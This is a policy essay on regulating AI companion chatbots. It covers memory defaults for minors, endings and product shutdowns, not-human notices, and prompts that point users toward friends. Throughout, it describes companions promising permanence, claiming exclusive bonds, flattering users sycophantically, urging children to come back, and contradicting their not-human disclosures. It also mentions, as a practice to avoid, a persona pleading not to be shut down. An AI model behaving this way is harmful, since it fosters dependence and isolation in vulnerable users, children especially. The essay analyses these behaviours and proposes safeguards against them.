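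The first problem is that a relationship with a chatbot has no natural endpoint. Human friendships end when people die, move away, quarrel or come to want different things. None of this happens to a chatbot, so the user has to end the relationship, and some find it hard to do so without guilt. Around 2022 a Replika user wrote on Reddit about realising that the companion's existence depended on their conversations. The user knew it was a program, but still wanted to be sure it would be all right if they could no longer write to it. They would not delete the account because that might erase the companion.

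For someone who feels like this, "I'll always be here" is a burden as well as a comfort. People can lose touch with old friends without doing anything wrong. But if Leo will always be there, Maya can't lose touch with him that way, because she would be leaving someone who is waiting for her.

Knox and colleagues count a companion as harmful if people end up worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. By that definition, to call a companion that never leaves harmful, they only need to show that one with a healthy ending is possible. They admit that human relationships often end in terrible grief, and that it is unclear whether such endings do less harm than a companion that never leaves. Their argument therefore gives designers a reason to try building endings into companions, but it doesn't establish that a lasting companion is bad for people.

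The second fault is "vulnerability to product sunsetting", meaning that a company may stop supporting the companion. This problem is older than language models. In Japan, people held mourning ceremonies for Sony's AIBO robot dogs after repair services ended. In 2013, players protested when Electronic Arts closed Pet Society, a game in which they looked after virtual pets. Eternime, a startup that tried to build replicas of dead relatives that would "live forever", no longer exists.

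### Three companions that changed or disappeared

In February 2023, the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play from the app in an update. Users reported mourning and worse mental health, much as if they had lost a partner, and the company reversed course, according to Goutbeek (2026) in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) found that the more strongly users felt the companion was no longer the same individual, the more they mourned and the less they valued the new version. An operator that promises a companion will not change can therefore break that promise even if it keeps the companion's name and history.

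Soulmate, a smaller companion app, shut down in September 2023. Jaime Banks surveyed its users around that time for *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024). Some were nearly indifferent, while others described something like a bereavement. Some tried to recreate their companion on another service.

GPT-4o was a general-purpose model, and many of the people who grieved for it had never signed up for a companion. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's main interface without warning, then brought it back within days. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day, but ChatGPT has so many users that this is a large number of people.

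These accounts show that the distress can be severe, but not what share of users grieved, because people who post about a loss or answer a survey about it are probably those it hurt most.

It is harder to say whether the two companies were right to reverse course. Bringing GPT-4o back relieved people's distress, but it also returned them to a model known for sycophancy. Goutbeek also points to a commercial motive. People stay on a social network because their friends are there, but nothing similar ties them to a chatbot, so attachment to a particular AI system is an effective way to keep customers. An operator that lets its chatbot promise permanence strengthens that attachment and will face a worse backlash when it retires the model.

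### How a chatbot remembers

After training, a language model ordinarily starts every conversation in the same state, whatever Maya has told it before, and works only from the text it receives. Persistent memory comes from separate software that saves short facts, a summary or a searchable copy of the messages during or after a conversation. One entry might read, "Maya's friend Priya is moving house in June." When Maya next writes, the software picks out entries that seem relevant and adds them to the text the model reads before replying. Leo can then ask how the move went.

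Maya sees only the question. If a friend asked it, she could assume the friend had been thinking about her. Leo's software retrieved the entry just before replying, but the question feels much the same to her.

In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) explains how memory strengthens a companion chatbot's other behaviours. In one example, a chatbot remembers that a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises to always be there. Later, when the child feels misunderstood, the chatbot encourages them to come back and talk. Each message might pass a check on its own, but over several months the messages could teach the child to turn to the chatbot first.

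Because memory is separate software, an operator can change it without retraining the model. The operator can stop saving information, save it but keep it out of later conversations, or delete it after a fixed time. It can also let users see and edit what it has saved. Knox and colleagues see a drawback in editing, because someone who can reset a companion to an earlier state may do so after every quarrel and never practise making up.

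### Three defaults for children

The EU, California and Colorado would each turn memory off for minors by default, but they do it at different points.

| | EU KIDS Act proposal, Article 14(1)(b) | California's SB 1119 | Colorado's draft Rule 11.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the default prevents | Using earlier interactions in later ones | Keeping conversations for more than 48 hours | Keeping earlier sessions to personalise later ones, or training on the minor's data |
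| Who can turn memory on | Unclear | A parent | The minor or a parent |
| Provision for safety | Reuse allowed where necessary for safety | Crisis referral, and a notice to a linked parent within 12 hours | Data may be kept for the minimum period needed to safeguard the minor |
| Status | Proposed in September 2026 | Applies from July 2027 | Draft of August 2026, under a law that takes effect in January 2027 |

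The European Commission's proposal covers both companions and general chatbots that minors can use. According to Roeingh, its explanatory text supports restricting memory because memory lets a system build up sensitive information about a child and can reinforce harmful patterns over time. A limit on reuse addresses the harmful patterns better than the build-up of information, since Leo could stop mentioning Maya's secrets while his operator still had them on file. Other EU law on personal data would have to cover the stored copy.

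The limit would also affect some adults. Galissaire (2026) writes in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the proposal's duties apply unless the provider has established through an age check that the user is over 18. If Maya were 45 and refused the check, Leo would forget her by default.

A California bill goes further by requiring deletion. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in late June, describes a default "ephemeral mode" that permanently deletes a child's conversations from the operator's systems within 48 hours. Only a parent can change this default, by agreeing to persistent memory. The bill defined persistent memory to include "information or analysis" from earlier conversations, so an operator could not avoid the rule by deleting Maya's messages and keeping a note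 that she is lonely on Sundays.

Deletion protects children from leaks and from a companion that stores too much about them, but it also destroys evidence. Megan Garcia could quote in her complaint what a character had written to her son. If a chatbot isolates a child over several months and the operator deletes each conversation after two days, the family may have no record to show a court unless someone saved a copy.

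California's default also relies on parents knowing enough to make a sensible choice. In a YouGov survey in France of 970 children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while parents of children that age put the figure at 26%. Among the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, also reports that only 32% of parents felt sufficiently supported in guiding their children's use. A parent who thinks a child uses the chatbot for homework may well agree to let it remember what the child tells it.

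The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* would require operators to give minors a setting that controls whether the service keeps information from earlier sessions to personalise later ones. The rules would also require tools that let parents manage the settings. The final wording may differ, because the Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) planned to circulate a revised draft by September 23 and take comments until at least October 26.

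Giving minors control over the memory setting respects their privacy from their parents, which can matter a great deal to a teenager who is trying out a new name or pronouns. But the most attached teenagers have the most reason to turn memory on, and a persona could ask them to. A request like "I hate that I won't remember this tomorrow. Can you switch my memory on?" would be effective. Another part of the draft addresses this kind of pressure. When the department judges whether an operator has taken reasonable measures, it may consider whether the operator tests its safeguards against expressions of loneliness or distress that encourage minors to keep chatting. A simpler rule would forbid the chatbot to bring up the memory setting and let minors change it only on the settings page.

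All three rules leave unclear what counts as an earlier conversation. In many companion apps, the user has a single chat with each character, which continues for months. An operator could argue that a message from March is still part of the current conversation, so using it doesn't involve memory. A rule could prevent this by setting a fixed period, for example by treating any message more than a day old as part of an earlier conversation.

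Teenagers can also restore a chatbot's memory by hand, as some of the Reddit users already did. More of them might do so if chatbots didn't keep memories by default, and the most devoted users would put the most effort into it.

No trial has tested whether children become less attached to a chatbot that forgets. They probably do, since a shared past is much of what users say they would miss. But Leo could forget every conversation with Maya and still tell her each evening that he loves her and will never leave. The EU proposal's wider ban on designs likely to create emotional dependence might cover that promise. Colorado's draft says operators should test for claims of unique understanding and requests for secrecy, among other things, but it doesn't list promises of permanence.

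Switching to the new defaults could be painful for existing users. Colorado's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots*, and the draft applies the protective setting to "any account". If operators simply turn memory off that day, teenagers who have talked to the same character for a year will find that it has lost its memory of them. Operators would then be repeating Replika's mistake, this time to comply with a state rule. They should warn existing users and show them how to save what they want to keep.

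### What a forgetful chatbot misses

Memory can also protect people. Imagine that Maya is 15 and tells Leo on Monday that she has been thinking about suicide. On Tuesday she writes that she has given Priya all her sketchbooks and feels calmer. Giving away treasured things can be a warning sign, and anyone who remembered what she said on Monday would want to ask her about it. A chatbot that had forgotten would probably praise her generosity.

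California's rule gives the operator 48 hours to delete a conversation, so what Maya wrote to the chatbot Leo on Monday might still exist on Tuesday. Leo might not be able to use it, though, because persistent memory requires a parent's consent. The notice to parents may matter more. If Maya's account is linked to a parent's and shows a substantial risk of serious harm, the operator must by default notify the parent within 12 hours. A parent who knows about Monday's conversation can do far more for her than a chatbot that remembers it. But the notice doesn't help if the accounts aren't linked, and it could make matters worse if she was writing about trouble at home. The operator could also miss a risk that built up slowly, because Monday's conversation would be gone by Thursday.

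Colorado's draft allows an operator to keep data for the minimum period needed to safeguard a minor, whatever the memory setting. Operators will need that permission because the draft defines "repeated or severe crisis indicators" to include signs of suicidal thinking that recur throughout a user's interactions, and an operator that keeps nothing can't tell that a sign has recurred. The state also expects operators to use previous interactions when they reassess whether someone is a minor. It is therefore asking companies to keep information about children for protection but not for friendship, which is sensible but requires two separate kinds of record.

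The EU's exception would let a chatbot reuse earlier information where this is necessary for safety. That covers Maya's case if the system recognised Monday's message as serious and saved it. Deciding what is necessary is difficult because nobody can be sure in advance which details will matter. A cautious provider could argue that it has to keep everything, which would leave the rule with almost no effect. If the provider keeps only explicit statements about suicide, it will miss a child who grows a little more hopeless each week without mentioning suicide.

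A second problem is that the chatbot could misuse the information. If the persona can draw freely on a safety record, Leo might tell Maya, "I was the one who was there for you on Monday." By preserving a record of the worst night of her life, the exception would have given the chatbot its most persuasive material for claiming an exclusive bond with her.

The exception would work better if providers had to keep the safety record separate from the persona's memory. The record could hold a date and a risk level, but not Maya's own words. On Tuesday the software would prompt the model to ask how she is and have crisis support ready, but would give it no details of what she had said to bring up. The record should expire after a set period unless new signs appear, and Maya should know that it exists.

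Keeping a limited record of a child's suicidal disclosures also has drawbacks. A system that misreads a dark joke will keep checking on someone who was never in danger. A child who knows about the record may decide not to tell the chatbot anything, and some of these children will have told nobody else. Even so, a limited record that the operator explains openly is better than leaving each provider to decide alone what "necessary" means. Adults who turn memory off for privacy need something similar, since they can also disclose suicidal thoughts one evening and return the next.

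### How to end a companion

None of the three memory defaults covers what an operator owes its users when it retires a model or closes a service. Knox and colleagues attribute this gap partly to the lack of a norm, so far, that companies offer continuity plans or help with the transition. The proposals below are largely untested and apply to adults as much as to children.

Honest wording is the easiest change to make. Leo can truthfully say "I'm here if you want to talk tonight" and leave out "always". If Maya asks whether he will always be there, he could answer, "No. The company that runs me might change me or shut me down one day. What made you think of it?" If she is in danger when she asks, the chatbot should deal with the danger first, which it can do without making a false promise. An operator that wants to reassure people could guarantee that the current version of Leo will stay available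 until a set date, such as the end of June, and users could hold the company to that.

Advance notice gives people time to get used to the loss and say goodbye. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o twice, once with no warning and once with about two weeks' notice. Nobody knows how much notice is best. A few days is too little for someone who has talked to a companion daily for years, but a long countdown could keep people preoccupied with the loss. Operators shouldn't use the countdown to sell anything, and the persona shouldn't plead not to be shut down. A notice in the interface is safer than a farewell speech from the persona, at least as the first news of the closure.

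A useful export would contain the conversations, saved memories and persona description in a format that other services can read. It would weaken the lock-in that Goutbeek describes, because users could leave without losing everything. It can't preserve the companion itself, though, because much of a character's manner comes from the model. Exports also create risks. Maya's file will contain things that Priya told her in confidence, and a 15-year-old could use an export to recreate Leo on a service with no protections for minors.

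Knox and colleagues also suggest ways to keep a discontinued companion running, such as insurance that pays for the servers or a contract that obliges the company to release its code. This would spare people a sudden loss but worsen the other fault, the lack of a natural endpoint, since the companion could outlive even its company. Releasing a model also means nobody can correct it later. For a model as sycophantic as GPT-4o could be, that is a strong reason to retire it and put the effort into helping its users.

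The most ambitious proposal is gradual withdrawal. Knox and colleagues imagine a companion designed to act more independent over time, rest for longer periods or reach the end of its story. One of their examples is the Tamagotchi, a digital pet from the 1990s. Children were upset when a neglected Tamagotchi died, but some well-kept ones grew up, found a partner and moved away. Users might accept a happy departure like that more easily than a deletion.

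A lonely adult whose companion announces that it wants more time to itself might also feel rejected, and could conclude that even software has tired of them. The companion would be claiming a wish it probably doesn't have, which is the same kind of false statement as "I was lonely without you", though made for a kinder reason. A story with an ending makes sense for a child if everyone treats it as a story, but with an adult who thinks of the chatbot as a partner, it would be more honest to reduce its role openly. The operator would give the closing date, stop the persona from starting conversations, and let the user decide how to spend the remaining time.

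All of this takes money and staff, and a company that is closing may have neither. Even a free export needs servers that keep running after subscription payments stop. A duty to end companions well would therefore have to apply while the operator is still solvent, for example by requiring it to set aside enough money to run the service through the notice period.

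## Prompts that point users toward other people

Most design rules for companion chatbots forbid certain behavior, such as making jealous remarks or promising to stay forever. A chatbot could obey all of them and still be the only one a user confides in. Some rules therefore ask operators to add something to the chat, such as a notice, a suggestion or a phone number. Four of these additions look similar on screen but serve different purposes.

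| Intervention | Trigger | What the user might see | What it should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not-human notice | The start of a chat, then a timer | "You are talking to an AI, not a person." | What the user believes or keeps in mind |
| Break suggestion | A timer | "You've been chatting for two hours. How about a break?" | How long the session lasts |
| Human-connection prompt | Something the user writes, or a pattern over weeks | "Does Priya know how bad this week was?" | Whom the user turns to |
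| Crisis referral | Signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | A suicide hotline's number | Whether the user is safe now |

Confusing everyday suggestions to talk to a friend with crisis referrals can do harm. A user who mentions that Sundays are dull and gets a hotline number may decide never to mention loneliness again. "Maybe talk to a friend" is not enough for a user who is thinking about suicide, because the friend may be asleep or not know what to do.

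A message can also be less effective when the persona delivers it. If Leo suggests the break, he may say, "Go and stretch, I'll be right here waiting," which ends the session but invites Maya back. New York lets operators give the not-human notice in speech or in writing, and China lets them put a time reminder in the dialogue or in a pop-up. A pop-up is safer because Leo can't add anything to it, although he can still comment on it afterwards. Washington's law partly addresses this problem for users of all ages by requiring operators to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing anything that conflicts with the not-human notice, which would probably cover "Ignore that, we both know I'm real."

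### How often the law requires notices

New York's interval appears in the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025). California's is in SB 243, the state's first companion chatbot law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025). The law has applied since January 1, 2026, according to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026). The Chinese rules are in China's Interim Measures, which the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa translated in full as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

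| Law | Who it covers | Not-human notice | Break or time reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, since November 2025 | All users | At the start (once a day is enough), then every three hours | None |
| California's SB 243, since January 2026 | Users the operator knows are minors | A disclosure, then a notice every three hours | Part of the same three-hour notice |
| California's SB 243 | Everyone else | Only if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human | None |
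| Washington, from January 2027 | All users | At the start, then every three hours | None |
| Washington | Known minors, and users of chatbots directed at minors | At the start, then every hour | None |
| China, since July 2026 | All users | Required, with an extra pop-up at signs of dependence | Every two hours |

Suppose Maya talks to Leo, a companion chatbot, from nine in the evening until a little after midnight. In New York she would see a notice at nine and another at midnight, whatever her age. In Washington she would see the same two notices if she were 45, but if the operator knew she was 15, she would also see notices at ten and eleven. In China she would get a reminder at eleven to watch the time. In California an adult Maya might see no notice if a reasonable person would realise Leo was software. An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required the three-hour notice for every user,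 according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

People who chat for ten minutes at a time, like those in the British trial, would see at most the opening notice under these laws.

California's three-hour notice may soon matter little. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a set of child protection bills that included limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Once SB 1119's one-hour default applies, a child will normally reach the third hour only if a parent has changed the limit.

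China's two-hour reminder applies to all users. Latham & Watkins' summary ties it to users who show signs of dependence, but in the Measures that condition applies only to the extra pop-up telling users that an AI wrote the replies. The Measures also require operators to offer periodic "reality reminders" for minors, but set no interval.

None of the three American laws requires a chatbot to suggest that a user see a friend. Washington's comes closest, but it does so only for minors, and a chatbot could comply without ever mentioning the user's friends. The text passed by the Washington State Legislature requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent replies designed to isolate a minor from family or friends, and replies that encourage a minor to keep things from parents or other trusted adults.

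Crisis referrals are different because all four jurisdictions require operators to respond to suicidal users of any age. New York's law names the 988 hotline as one possible referral, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*. In Washington, an operator's protocol must also cover eating disorders. In China, an operator that notices extreme emotional swings must produce calming replies and encourage the user to seek help. If the user's life is in danger, the operator must contact a guardian or an emergency contact, whose details it collects when the user registers. This can help someone who would never call a hotline, but it also takes away their choice of whom to tell.

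All of these duties depend on the chatbot recognising the danger. In *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, participants found that the apps Wysa and Replika eventually recognised a crisis, but took too long, needed the user to state a serious risk directly, and sometimes replied in ways likely to cause further harm. A human-connection prompt has an advantage because it can come weeks before anyone is in danger.

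### Do reminders reduce attachment?

In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo made the main case against recurring notices that a chatbot is not human. Laestadius is a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Campos-Castillo studies media and technology at Michigan State University. They argue that the notices may not reduce attachment and may hurt people who are already isolated. The evidence is much stronger for some of their claims than for others.

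The best-supported claim is that people in relationships with chatbots already know they are talking to software and become attached anyway. Several studies have found this, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. It also fits the case of the teenager on Reddit who felt guilty about hurting a chatbot despite knowing it wasn't real. But studies of attached users leave out anyone who didn't become attached because they knew the chatbot was software. These studies show that people can become attached despite knowing this, but not that reminders never help.

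Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also warn that reminders could strengthen attachment. They combine two findings: people confide in chatbots partly because software won't judge them or gossip about them, and confiding makes people feel closer. Research supports each finding, but the conclusion about reminders is an inference. It is also hard to reconcile with their first claim. If Maya already knows what Leo is, a notice gives her no new reason to confide in him. It could still encourage her to confide by making her think about what he is, but that might also weaken her feelings for him, as supporters of reminders hope.

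Their third claim is that reminders can cause distress. Laestadius says that telling isolated people that their one source of support isn't human "may backfire by making them feel even more alone". The evidence is research that found a "bittersweet paradox", in which people take comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it is artificial, but this finding does not show how much a reminder adds to the sadness. Taenyun Kim, a doctoral student who studies and uses chatbots, predicted that a reminder would make him feel miserable and lonelier than before, according to The State News' *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026).

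Campos-Castillo's warning that a reminder might lead a vulnerable person to think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot is the most serious claim about reminders, but it has the least support. She cites one young person's final message. In Higley (2026), *Ask the expert*, she also mentions two teenagers who had written about moving to another reality, but says it is unclear whether that interest led to risky chatbot use or whether outside stress caused both. These cases justify care over the wording and timing of reminders, but they can't show that reminders raise the risk, because no reminder appears to have played a part in them.

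The wording of the New York notice weakens the critique a little. Campos-Castillo told Higley that the notice must say the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". That phrase comes from a bill published by the New York State Senate, which would have required the notice to appear in bold capitals. The enacted section requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human. Someone like Maya, who has never thought Leo was human, would learn nothing new from that. The bill's version would have contradicted Leo's "I love you", and so could have corrected a belief she did hold and hurt her much more.

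One defense of reminders that a companion is an AI is that they interrupt users, which matters more than telling them what they already know. Alex Bores, a New York state lawmaker, accepts that people know a companion is an AI but says they start to react to it as if it were human. He thinks an interruption can disrupt the process of becoming attached, according to Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. Governor Kathy Hochul's office listed the notices under the heading "Interrupt extended use", in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*.

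In a health advisory, the American Psychological Association has also encouraged developers to build in regular reminders. The advisory doesn't answer Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's objections, because their criticism was partly a response to it.

Bores's argument is plausible, but it supports a break suggestion at least as well as a not-human notice. If the interruption itself helps, "You've been here for three hours" would interrupt Maya just as well without telling her that her companion isn't a person. California's notice for minors combines both messages, so even if minors chatted less after seeing it, nobody could tell which message was responsible.

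Researchers also disagree about when to show a notice. In *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, Frei and Sparzynski (2025) suggest that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, where the risk of dependence is greatest. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think a reminder is most likely to hurt in those same conversations, when someone has turned to the chatbot because they are lonely. Both could be right, because a reminder may hurt most while a bond is forming.

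The laws set the longest allowed gap between notices, so an operator can't skip one because Maya is upset, but it can show one early. If she changes the subject from her father's illness to a film after two and a half hours, that is a better time for the notice than the middle of her next painful story. The opening notice is easier to defend because it comes before the user has disclosed anything. Washington will start requiring hourly notices for 15-year-olds in January, and it is not yet clear how the repetition will affect them.

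### Protective friction

In *Are We Still Rational Actors?*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Xin, Shen and colleagues (2026) question the assumption, on which notices rely, that someone who has the facts will decide sensibly. They argue that a companion's affection, constant availability and memory of its users gradually change how those users make decisions. Telling users once what the product is does little about a change that builds up over months. They want regulators to constrain the interaction itself.

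One of their proposals is "protective friction", which means deliberately making it harder to continue a conversation at high-risk moments. They list stronger interruptions, cooling-off periods, referral to human support and limits on late-night use. They would also have operators look for signs of risk beyond suicide and self-harm, including exclusive dependence, withdrawal from other people, excessive intimate commitments and sustained emotional manipulation. As these signs build up in a long conversation, the system would automatically increase its protection.

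If Maya writes at one in the morning, for the third night running, that only Leo understands her, the app could hold Leo's next reply for a minute and show a plain screen that says, "It's after one again. Do you want to leave this until tomorrow?" She could still carry on after the minute. This pause responds to what is happening in the chat, unlike a time limit.

The proposal covers adults as well as minors because Xin and colleagues think vulnerability varies with a person's situation and isn't limited to a few weak groups. Campos-Castillo similarly told The State News that adults are more at risk of dependence when they lose their usual support, for example after leaving childhood friends behind or retiring from a job where they knew everyone.

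Friction is appealing because operators have used the same principle to make leaving hard. But Xin and colleagues describe it in only a few lines. They don't say how many warning signs make a moment high-risk or how long a cooling-off period should last, and they report no test of friction. An operator would also have to analyse intimate conversations closely to know when to step in.

Late-night limits are the riskiest of the proposed measures because someone locked out at 3 a.m. may have nobody else to talk to. A cooling-off period would also be the wrong response to a suicidal user, so the crisis referral must come first and the helpline must stay available throughout. For adults, a pause they can wait out is much easier to justify than a lock, because it gives them time to reconsider and leaves the decision to them.

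### Does encouragement lead to real contact?

None of the trials described earlier directly tested the central claim behind human-connection prompts, which is that people act on them. No trial randomly assigned people to a chatbot that encouraged them to see friends and then counted how many did.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn, in which preparing with an AI made people more likely to go ahead with a difficult conversation. Everyone in the experiment already had a person and a reason in mind, so the result supports helping someone with a plan but is much weaker evidence for telling a lonely person to reach out to somebody.

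Researchers who study mental health chatbots have for some time recommended prompts that point users toward other people. *Recommendations for Mental Health Chatbot Conversations*, a review of published advice, includes suggestions that chatbots help users find human contacts and care, and that users name a trusted person to contact in an emergency. These are recommendations rather than study results. Four of the reviewed articles also recommended that chatbots contact users first, with recommendations and reminders. If such a message invited a minor to come back for emotional support, it would count as a manipulative technique under Washington's law. Operators would have to distinguish reminders to contact other people, such as "Remember to ring your aunt today", from invitations to return to the chatbot, such as "Come and tell me about your day".

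A prompt also has to suit the reason someone isn't talking to people. When Campos-Castillo asks young people how they feel about getting support from chatbots, they overwhelmingly say they value support from humans, though many feel they lack the opportunity to get it. Kim could go to the campus health centre, but he has to book and wait, while a chatbot is already on his phone. People like him already value human contact, so a useful prompt makes it easier to get instead of telling them it matters.

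### How a prompt fails

The most common failure is probably repeating the same prompt too often. "Have you thought about talking to a friend?" may be a good question once, but if it follows every sad message, users will learn to skip it, and they may also skip a crisis referral that looks the same. Measuring how often a chatbot redirects users can make this worse, because a developer can raise that score by adding a stock sentence to every reply.

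Redirection can also feel like rejection. If Maya writes three paragraphs about her father's illness and gets back "It sounds as though you should share this with someone close to you", she may conclude that she has said too much. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, a review, reports that failures in human-like products, such as password errors, may make people feel rejected and cause more negative emotion than the same failures in other products. A redirection is different from a password error, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that a chatbot's redirection could make users feel rejected too. To reduce that risk, the chatbot should first respond to what Maya wrote and bring up other people afterwards, if at all.

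A more dangerous prompt sends someone back to a person who hurts them. "Have you tried talking to your mum?" is ordinary advice for most 15-year-olds, but it is terrible if the child's mother hits them. The child may not have mentioned the abuse, and a chatbot that praises openness with parents makes it harder to bring up. Rules that assume a safe home, such as China's duty to contact a guardian, carry the same risk. A chatbot can avoid much of this risk by asking "Is there an adult you feel safe with?" instead of naming a parent. The child can then name a teacher or an aunt, and if there is no one, the chatbot can offer a child protection helpline.

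A prompt to "reach out to a loved one" doesn't help a housebound widower who has no one to call. The trial in which new students texted a stranger suggests that contact with someone new might help him, although he probably has fewer potential friends around him than they did. A chatbot could ask him about people he used to see or help him find a phone group for people who share an interest. If he doesn't want any of this, the chatbot should accept that.

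An operator could turn these points into a rule for users of all ages: *The chatbot may suggest contact with other people, but only after it has responded to what the user wrote. It must not suggest anyone whom the user has described as violent or frightening, and it must drop the suggestion if the user declines. If the user may be in danger, the crisis protocol applies instead.* Suggesting contact is optional because requiring it would bring back the stock sentences. The rule protects users only from people they have already described as violent or frightening, so the open question about a safe adult should remain the default for minors.

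### A prompt about one friend

Suppose Maya tells Leo, her companion chatbot, that she has had an awful week and that nobody at work noticed. A generic prompt would be "It might help to reach out to a friend or loved one." Maya would still have to choose someone, decide whether her week was bad enough to mention, find the words and suggest a time. Any of these steps could stop her, and it is easier to keep talking to Leo.

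A specific prompt can make it easier for Maya to reach out: "That sounds exhausting, especially with nobody noticing. You said Priya went through something similar last year. Would you want to tell her? It could be as short as 'Rough week. Are you free for a walk on Saturday?'" The chatbot first acknowledges what Maya said, then suggests one person for a reason Maya gave and offers a message she could send in ten seconds. A walk on Saturday is also a small enough request that Priya can easily say yes, or say no without hurting Maya.

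This version fits what Maheshka, Folk and Dunn found about preparation, though they didn't test it. Unlike the generic prompt, it requires Leo to remember Priya. If Maya is 15 and the memory rules planned in California, Colorado and the EU apply, he may have only what she has told him in the current conversation. He could then ask "Who would you normally tell?" and build the message around her answer. Asking may be better anyway, because Priya could be the reason for the awful week and Maya might not have told Leo.

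A user who asks the chatbot to draft every message to a friend may come to feel unable to write without it, and the friend would be reading the chatbot's words. The chatbot should offer a first line, let the user change it, and do less each time. Rehearsal leaves the conversation itself to the user, as it did for a teenager who practiced with a chatbot before confessing to a crush.

The last line of the reply also matters. "Send it, and have a good walk" lets her leave the conversation, while "Send it, then come back and tell me everything she says" asks her to report back to Leo about her own friend.

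## How laws turn the rules into duties, and the objections

A legal duty is harder to escape than a company's own rule against exclusivity claims, which the company can drop at any time. But a legislature has to settle questions that a company can leave open, including how hard an operator must try to comply and how it should identify children.

Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Ten give minors extra protection, while New York and Rhode Island treat all users alike. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

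The table compares the tests for dependence and isolation in four state laws, China's Interim Measures and the European Commission's proposed KIDS Act. The California entry is for SB 1119, the state's second companion chatbot law.

| Law | Status | Whom the test protects | What it targets | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, HB 2225 | Applies from January 2027 | Known minors, and users of chatbots directed at minors | Outputs designed to promote isolation or exclusive reliance | Take reasonable measures |
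| Connecticut, SB 5 | Applies from January 2027 | Users the operator knows or has reason to believe are minors | The same outputs, as part of a technique intended to extend interaction | Take measures that meet or exceed industry standards |
| Colorado, HB 26-1263 | Applies from January 2027, with detailed rules in draft in August 2026 | Known minors | Responses that simulate emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports | Take reasonable measures, according to the draft |
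| California, SB 1119 | Applies from July 2027 | Minors, or everyone if the operator doesn't determine ages | Claims of special understanding, and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support | Take reasonable measures |
| China, Interim Measures | In force since July 2026 | All users | Inducing emotional dependence or damaging real relationships | Not do it |
| EU, KIDS Act proposal, Article 14(1)(a) | Proposed in September 2026 | Minors, and anyone who hasn't passed an age check | Designs likely to create emotional dependence | Avoid such designs |

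Only China's test is in force today, and it is the only one that protects every adult.

### Effort, intention and effect

One bad reply doesn't automatically put an operator in breach of the four state laws. The Washington State Legislature requires "reasonable measures", so an operator that trained its model against exclusivity claims, tested it and fixed the failures it found would have a defence if Leo made one such claim. This is fair to operators, because nobody can guarantee what a language model will write, but it is harder on families, who would have to show what the company failed to do while the company holds most of the evidence.

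The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) measures operators' efforts against "industry standards", but its section on minors doesn't identify those standards. The IEEE standard on simulated empathy and OpenAI's published rule on real-world ties might count. But if most operators do little, a company could meet the standard by doing equally little.

Connecticut's law on companions for minors is much less strict than some legal commentary suggests. DLA Piper (2026) reported that operators could not offer minors a companion if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion was capable of certain harmful behaviour, and Tobey and colleagues repeated this in September. That test is not in the section on minors in the Public Act, the version that became law, so the commentary probably reflects an earlier version of the bill. An operator could fail the foreseeability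 test however hard it tried to comply, because almost any language model is capable of a possessive reply.

The Washington and Connecticut laws also depend on purpose. Washington's clause covers outputs "designed to promote isolation from family or friends", but nobody designs a language model's individual replies. A court could decide that an output meets this test if its evident point is to separate the user from other people, or it could require proof that someone at the company wanted this. Connecticut's law makes the case harder to prove because the output must also belong to a technique "intended to extend interaction". A regulator would look for evidence in the instructions and training, such as a system prompt that calls Leo possessive or a training reward for longer sessions.

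Colorado's test doesn't mention purpose, but its wording doesn't make clear whose dependence it covers. The Colorado Department of Law, whose draft rules interpret the act, describes the duty as preventing a response that "simulates emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports". Leo simulates dependence when he says "I need you", but the greater worry is that Maya will come to depend on him. The Colorado General Assembly's summary refers to dependence "between an AI service and minors", which could mean dependence in either direction. The Colorado House Democrats describe the target as dependence created through false claims to be human, romantic or sexual conversations, or role-play with a minor. None of these descriptions clearly covers a chatbot that acts as a nonsexual friend and disparages the user's other friends.

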